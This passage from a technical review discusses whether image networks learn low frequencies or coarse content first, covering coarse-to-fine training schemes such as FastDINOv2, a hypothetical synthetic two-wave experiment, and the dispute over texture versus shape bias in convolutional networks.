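| Hibou-L, trained on tissue images | Tissue | Stable at first, then worse |
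| CONCH, trained on tissue images and text | Tissue | Sharply worse |

The researchers conclude that CLIP and CONCH are heavily biased towards low frequencies, but these two models may instead perform badly on unfamiliar images. Their fixed image networks learned from ordinary pictures, and only the final linear layer could adapt to the filtered ones, so this design does not fully avoid the main objection. DINOv2's improvement is more informative, because unfamiliarity should have lowered its accuracy.

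Pretraining also did not guarantee a better result. On tissue images, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 84% with full images and 88% without the lowest frequencies. The pretrained models CONCH and Hibou-L reached 82% and 90%, though both have more than ten times as many weights as the ResNet-50.

### Training on coarse images first

An experimenter can also remove frequencies for only part of training. *FastDINOv2* does this for DINOv2, which learns by comparing different crops of the same image. For the first 75% of training, the model receives crops at half their usual width and height. This removes most of the fine detail and cuts the number of image patches by three quarters. For the remaining 25%, it receives full-size crops, with a random square in each image filled with Gaussian noise.

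Training a ViT-B network on ImageNet-1k took 10.32 days with FastDINOv2, against 16.64 with ordinary DINOv2. A linear classifier on the finished model reached 76.2% accuracy, against 77.8% for ordinary DINOv2, and the average error on corrupted images was almost the same (56.7% against 56.5%). The paper lists the ordinary run as 250 epochs in one place and 200 in another. FastDINOv2 ran for 200, so some of the saved time may come from training for fewer epochs.

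An experiment on a smaller dataset with 100 classes separated the effect of coarse images from that of the noise squares. The figures are accuracies on corrupted test images.

| Corruption | DINOv2 | Coarse images first | Coarse first, then noise squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 51.5% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Fog | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4% | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 29.6% | 57.5% |
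| Average of 19 types | 46.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

Coarse images alone did not improve average robustness. The model did slightly better on corruptions that change coarse content and slightly worse on noise, which is why the researchers describe the finished model as biased towards high frequencies. Adding noise squares raised the average by six points, but about 86% of that gain came from the four types of noise in the test, where improvement was expected because the model had trained on noise.

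Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, tested the same idea without shrinking the images. Inspired by human infants, whose sight is blurry at birth, they trained networks on blurred images for the first 20% of the epochs, reducing the blur in steps. They then mixed some blurred images into the later epochs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, error on corrupted images fell from 25.0% to 18.8%, while error on ordinary images rose from 5.2% to 6.9%.

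Most of this robustness came from training on blurred images, regardless of when they appeared. In separate runs, blurring a random 20% of images throughout training lowered the error on corrupted images from 24.6% to 18.0%. The blur-first schedule lowered it to 17.6% but did slightly worse than random blurring on ordinary images.

### Learned first, or cheaper to process?

These schedules could save time even if networks had no preferred order for learning frequencies, because a smaller image takes less compute to process. Their success therefore doesn't show that networks naturally learn low image frequencies first.

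Blurring the early training images without shrinking them tests the effect of showing low frequencies first, separately from the compute saved by using smaller images. Yulin Wang and colleagues did this with DeiT-Small on ImageNet. Ordinary training reached 80.3% accuracy. The table shows the final accuracy when the early images contained only frequencies up to a given radius.

| Filtered epochs, out of 300 | Radius 40 | Radius 60 | Radius 80 |
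|---|---|---|---|
| First 75 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| First 150 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| First 225 | 79.4% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| All 300 | 78.3% | 79.6% | 80.0% |

Training on coarse content first improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points. It mostly did no harm, so the network could learn fine detail later. The practical benefit is that small images take less computation to process. EfficientTrain++ uses images 96 pixels wide for the first fifth of its training computation. Each one takes less than a fifth as much computation as a full-size image, so the network can make many more updates.

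The exact choice of frequencies matters less. Wang and colleagues made small images either by cropping the Fourier spectrum to its centre, which keeps only the low frequencies, or by ordinary downsampling, which lets in some high frequencies through aliasing. At the same 1.5-fold speed-up, cropping gave 80.4% accuracy with DeiT-Small and 81.4% with Swin-T, another transformer, while downsampling gave 80.3% and 81.0%.

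*FastDINOv2* compared runs of 200 epochs on the 100-class dataset. Training on full-size images throughout gave 73.9% accuracy, while using coarse images for the first 75% of epochs gave 78.1% with less computation. Starting with coarse images may have helped, but the runs also differed in other ways. The researchers restarted the optimiser when they switched to full-size images, and a 16-pixel patch of a half-size image covers four times as much of the scene. A run with the same restart and no change in image size would show how much the restart contributed.

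The timing of the improvement is also hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that early learning uses only coarse content and half-size images preserve all of it. If that were true, FastDINOv2 should have been faster than ordinary DINOv2 from the start. Instead, it took 2.64 hours to reach 55% accuracy, compared with 2.60 for DINOv2, and 5.28 hours to reach 65%, compared with 4.80. Each coarse image took less compute to process, so the FastDINOv2 run must have needed more images to reach the same accuracy. It was faster only later, reaching 78% in 13.1 hours instead of 23.0.

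How much detail the early images lack also matters. Raj and colleagues' strongest blur halves the amplitude of a wave with only three cycles across a CIFAR-10 image, which is far more severe than Yulin Wang and colleagues' filters. When Raj and colleagues used this blur for 20 epochs and then switched abruptly to 180 epochs of sharp images, error on ordinary images was 20.2%, compared with 5.4% for normal training. This result fits better with earlier work by Achille, Rovere and Soatto, which found that early blur can do permanent harm, than with the explanation from Raj and colleagues, who set out to challenge that work. They attribute the error to the network forgetting what it had learned from blurred images, but that should not make it bad at sharp images after 180 epochs of training on them.

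Testing whether the order matters would require a run that trains on the frequencies in reverse. Raj and colleagues tried a reversed schedule, and its error on ordinary images was 15.0%, against 6.6% for blur first. However, the reversed run had only 13 epochs of purely sharp images before blurred ones were added, while the blur-first run ended with 160 epochs in which most images were sharp. The two runs therefore differed in how much fine detail the training images contained, as well as in when it appeared.

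A better control would train one network on low-pass images and another on high-pass images for the same number of epochs, then train both on full images for the same number of epochs. The filtered images would need equal contrast and equally useful information. If both networks recovered equally well, the success of coarse-first training would mainly reflect the lower compute needed for small images and a network's ability to catch up. If only the coarse-first network did well, that would be much better evidence that learning benefits from this order, though it would not prove that a network follows the same order when it sees all frequencies from the start.

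## What synthetic data can and cannot show

An experimenter who builds images from chosen waves knows exactly which cues predict the label. Some conclusions are therefore more secure than they would be from a study of photographs, but others do not follow from synthetic data at all.

A single clear result can prove that an effect is possible or refute a universal claim. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored 249 cues that each predicted the label perfectly, so a network can ignore cues that it is able to learn. Basri and colleagues showed that a network without bias terms can represent $\cos 4\theta$ but not $\cos 3\theta$, so networks do not always learn lower function frequencies first, although most networks may.

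Experimenters can also use synthetic data to isolate a cause, by changing one part of the set-up and keeping the images the same. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, their convolutional networks no longer failed on any wave, so pooling was very probably a cause of the failures on those datasets.

Synthetic data cannot show how common or how large an effect is in photographs. The experimenter largely chooses the size of the effect in a toy dataset. For example, DenseNet-121 generalised for only a few waves when the noise was strong, but for every wave when there was no noise. Researchers can still use toy results to decide what to change in real images. Ricci and colleagues, for instance, flattened the amplitudes of ImageNet photographs and found that networks started learning later.

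### A hypothetical test of "low frequencies first"

Testing whether networks learn low image frequencies first requires images in which only frequency could make one cue easier to learn than the other. The design below is hypothetical, and its numbers are calculations, not experimental results.

Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and contains two waves of unit length plus noise:

$$x = a_L s_L v_L + a_H s_H v_H + w.$$

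The low wave $v_L$ completes two cycles across and one down. The high wave $v_H$ completes twelve across and six down, so its stripes have the same orientation. The signs $s_L$ and $s_H$ are each +1 or −1. $s_L$ matches the label in a share $p_L$ of the images and $s_H$ in a share $p_H$, independently of each other. The noise $w$ has equal power in every direction except along the two waves, where it has none. The label affects only the signs, so both classes have equal energy in every band. A network therefore cannot succeed by detecting that a band is missing, as it might have done in Wang and colleagues' datasets.

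The two waves have equal amplitudes, or either one has twice the amplitude of the other. Both have a predictivity of 0.9, or either one has 0.9 and the other 0.8. These three amplitude settings and three predictivity settings give nine datasets. The experimenter trains five models on each: logistic regression, a fully connected network, a convolutional network with pooling, the same network without pooling, and a vision transformer. With 20 random seeds for each pair of model and dataset, this takes 900 short training runs.

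At frequent checkpoints, the experimenter reverses the sign of one wave in the test images and records how much the model's logit changes. The wave counts as learned when the change reaches 1. The altered images resemble ones the model was trained on, because the two waves disagree in 18% of the training images when both predictivities are 0.9.

Logistic regression has no built-in preference for any wave, so it shows what the data alone would produce. At the start of training, the effect of a wave on its output grows at a speed proportional to

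$$a^2(2p-1).$$

Doubling the amplitude makes learning four times as fast, while raising the predictivity from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it only a third faster.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a result of the same form for a simplified model of very wide networks. A misleading cue dominates early training if $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the misleading cue and the true one, and $\alpha$ is the share of training images in which the misleading cue agrees with the label. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the misleading cue has to be only about 11% stronger than the true one, but at $\alpha = 0.75$ it has to be twice as strong. They leave "strength" undefined, so the theorem cannot predict which cue a network will learn first in a photograph. It is still a good reason to vary amplitude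 and predictivity together.

The design needs many seeds because chance can produce an apparent order. If networks have no preference, there is a 19% chance that the low wave will come first in at least four of five runs, but only a 2% chance that it will in at least 15 of 20. Biderman and colleagues also point out that runs near the threshold at which an ability emerges can fall into separate clusters. If ten runs used only the low wave and ten used only the high one, their average would look the same as if every network used both.

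| Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression learns the low wave first at equal amplitude and predictivity | The images contain an unintended difference, and the experimenter has to fix them |
| Every network learns the stronger wave first, whatever its frequency | Power sets the order, and the spectrum of photographs could explain why coarse content comes first |
| Every network learns the more predictive wave first, even at half the amplitude | Usefulness for the label sets the order, contrary to the linear formula |
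| At equal settings, only the network with pooling learns the low wave first | Pooling causes the preference |
| At equal settings, every network except logistic regression learns the low wave first | Networks have a general preference for low image frequencies, which the theory for fully connected networks does not predict |
| The order varies between seeds with no clear majority | The networks have no stable preference, or the experiment is too small to detect it |

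Even the fifth result would not prove that this preference causes networks to learn low frequencies first in photographs, because the spectrum of a photograph might have a much larger effect.

### Ways to misread the result

Cues often differ in more than one respect. In their review of shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which their eyes can hardly do. The digits in MNIST-CIFAR raise the same problem because they differ from the photographs in several ways.

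A task can also be too easy to reveal which wave a network learns first. With weak noise and a high learning rate, a network might learn both waves before the first checkpoint, and every architecture would look the same. A pilot run can show whether the two learning curves are far enough apart to measure.

The result may depend on the image size or the choice of waves. The high wave's stripes are 2.4 pixels apart in a 32-pixel image and 4.8 in a 64-pixel one. A filter three pixels wide covers a full cycle only in the smaller image, so a convolutional network might respond to the two images differently even though they contain the same number of cycles. Convolutional networks can also be biased toward patterns that combine distant frequencies. If another pair of waves reversed the order, "low frequencies first" would be the wrong description.

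What a model learns first can also differ from what it relies on after training. Suppose the low wave has amplitude 2 and predictivity 0.8, and the high wave has amplitude 1 and predictivity 0.9. Logistic regression starts learning the low wave three times as fast. After long training, reversing the low wave changes the logit by 2.8 and reversing the high wave changes it by 4.4, so the model follows the high wave whenever the two disagree. An experimenter who stopped training early would conclude that the model relies more on the low wave.

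The hardest mistake to notice is building a dataset that can only confirm what its maker expects. Someone who tests several pairs of waves and publishes only the pair for which the network shows the clearest preference will almost always find one. It helps to fix the settings in advance and to include conditions that should reverse the order in which the network learns the waves.

### Texture against shape

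Several of these problems appear in a long dispute over whether networks recognise objects by texture, such as fur, or by shape, meaning outlines and the arrangement of parts. Texture and shape are not the same as high and low image frequencies, because a sharp outline needs high frequencies and broad stripes are a low-frequency texture. But the dispute is also about which cue a network prefers, and researchers have tried to resolve it with artificial images.

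Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures from 16 categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. They counted how often people and networks chose the shape's category, ignoring answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. The other three networks tested also chose the texture more often than the shape.

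The researchers next replaced the textures in ImageNet with those of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images chose the shape 81% of the time, so convolution does not force a network to prefer texture. The new network coped better with almost all the distortions they tried but worse with blur, so a network that prefers shape can depend more on fine detail. They suggest that it did worse with blur because the paintings contained unusually strong high frequencies.

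Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether shape is harder to learn than texture. One dataset used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. Both cues are letters but differ in scale, so of their tests this one comes closest to comparing coarse and fine content. The researchers trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small ones. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to do so.

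This is a sound use of toy data, because it refutes the claim that convolutional networks cannot easily learn shape. To find out why they prefer texture after training on ImageNet, Hermann and colleagues added colour distortion, blur and noise to the ImageNet training images, used larger crops and trained for longer. ResNet-50's shape choices on a version of the conflict images rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They conclude that the preference for texture depends more on the data than on the architecture.

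### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the conflict images compare shape and texture unfairly. The transferred textures also contain colours and bits of outline. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A network that follows texture when the cues disagree might still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph.

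In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add that the cues are often unrecognisable. When convolutional networks could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. The usual score is a ratio, so it can hide such failures. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

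Kim and colleagues made new images that show shape and texture separately, using ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The two scores measure different things, because the cues compete only in the conflict images. The new score measures how well the network recognises each cue alone, for classes chosen to make that cue clear. The researchers also judge their benchmark partly by whether it ranks training methods as they expected, so agreement with those expectations is weak evidence.

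Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, so the cues did not compete. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using nine pieces for global shape and 36 for local shape. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. The table shows the share of its original accuracy each viewer kept.

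| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. The two ResNet-50 rows are good evidence that training matters, since both networks have the same architecture. The comparison between shape and texture is much weaker evidence that the networks depend mainly on local shape.

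### Are blur and patch shuffling cleaner tests?

Blur and patch shuffling avoid the strange hybrids that style transfer produces, but they remove different amounts of information. In Burgert and colleagues' checks, shuffling 36 pieces reduced a combined measure of shape to 0.18 of its original value, while blurring with a bilateral filter reduced the measure of texture only to 0.52. A network that depended heavily on texture might therefore still do well on the blurred images.

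Shuffling also adds ten straight seams to the picture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could affect the results, and that some training methods already use similar images. Cutout, for example, blanks out a square of each training picture. The improvement from 27.6% to 61.8% might therefore partly reflect training on broken-up images.

Neither blurring nor shuffling an image isolates a frequency band or a type of cue. Blurring weakens fine waves, including those that make outlines sharp. Shuffling pieces 37 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image scrambles the positions of waves with fewer than about six cycles across the image. It preserves much of the finer detail inside each piece but adds high frequencies at the seams.

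Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the treatments on one scale. They point out that shifting a picture by five pixels sharply lowers the usual shape measures without making the object any harder to recognise. Their alternative describes each image by handcrafted features and calculates $J$, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. The damage done by a treatment is then

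$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by smoothly warping the image instead of shuffling it. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. This is the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

The matching may not have caused the reversal, because the new treatments alone were enough to change the order for most networks. At one pair of settings that Jiang and colleagues had not matched for damage, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, and four of the five networks did worse under blur.

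Jiang and colleagues fitted the index's feature space to just 800 images, using up to 512 components, and measured the clean separation on those same images. Some of that separation is probably due to overfitting, and almost any change to the images would destroy that part. They also shrank the images to 128 pixels before calculating the features, while the networks received them at 224 pixels. The index therefore misses the loss of the finest detail and may underestimate how much blur damages a network's input. For now, the answer to whether networks rely more on shape or texture in photographs seems to vary with how the images are altered.

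In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measure shape recognition without comparing it to texture. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different one, such as an elephant, in another. A model gets credit only if it recognises both. Since both pictures use the same pieces, a model cannot tell them apart by the textures inside the pieces.

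An ordinary vision transformer got 24% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions, got 78%, even though their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same. Training on stylised images greatly increased the preference for shape in conflict images but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can therefore favour shape more in a conflict test because it got worse at using texture, without getting better at recognising how parts fit together.

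In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) trained small networks on a toy dataset of 28 by 28 pixel images showing squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots. Shape or texture alone was enough to identify the class. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. Kayyam draws the much broader conclusion that texture bias comes from convolution and will remain until researchers develop new architectures.

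The experiment shows that networks can prefer texture even when shape predicts the label perfectly. But all four types of network did better with texture alone than with shape alone, including a fully connected one with no convolutions. The texture-only images were also covered entirely in texture, which made that cue stronger than in training. At this size, a square and a circle differ mainly along their outlines, while the stripes and dots differ throughout the object. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images contradicts the claim that only a new architecture can change the preference.

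### Common patterns instead of simple ones

Networks may have no preference for simplicity itself if, as Biderman and colleagues suggest, they favour whatever patterns are most common in their training data. Simple and low-frequency patterns may just be common because of nature or the way people collect data. The same network would then learn complex patterns first if those were more common.

Texture bias could arise because networks see texture more often than whole outlines during training. In standard ImageNet training, each image is a random crop that may cover as little as 8% of the photograph. Almost any crop of a cat contains fur, but few contain the whole outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape choices rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. This result fits the explanation but does not establish it, because random cropping also makes the outline a less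 reliable guide to the label.

Spectral bias, one kind of simplicity bias, has at least one cause other than how often a pattern occurs. In Rahaman and colleagues' first curve-fitting experiment, all ten waves were equally common and equally strong, yet the network learned the low-frequency ones first. The order in which networks learn image frequencies could still depend on the data.

To test that, an experimenter could adapt the two-wave design so that each wave appears in a share $q$ of the images, independently of the label. For logistic regression, the initial learning speed is then proportional to $q\,a^2(2p-1)$. Suppose both waves are equally predictive when present, but one appears in every image with amplitude 1 and the other appears in a quarter of the images with amplitude 2. The two waves then have the same total power. The table gives the predictions for this hypothetical experiment.

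| What sets the order | High wave common, low wave rare but strong | Low wave common, high wave rare but strong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images with the wave | High first | Low first |
| Total power across the dataset | Both together | Both together |
| Amplitude within an image | Low first | High first |
| A preference for low image frequencies | Low first | Low first |

For photographs, a similar test could mix ordinary and stylised images in different proportions. Every image would keep the object's shape, but only the ordinary ones would keep its texture. If how often a feature occurs affects when networks learn it, they should learn shape earlier relative to texture as the share of stylised images grows. Separating this effect from that of a feature's strength would be harder, because researchers do not yet have a common scale for comparing the strength of an outline with that of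 a patch of fur.
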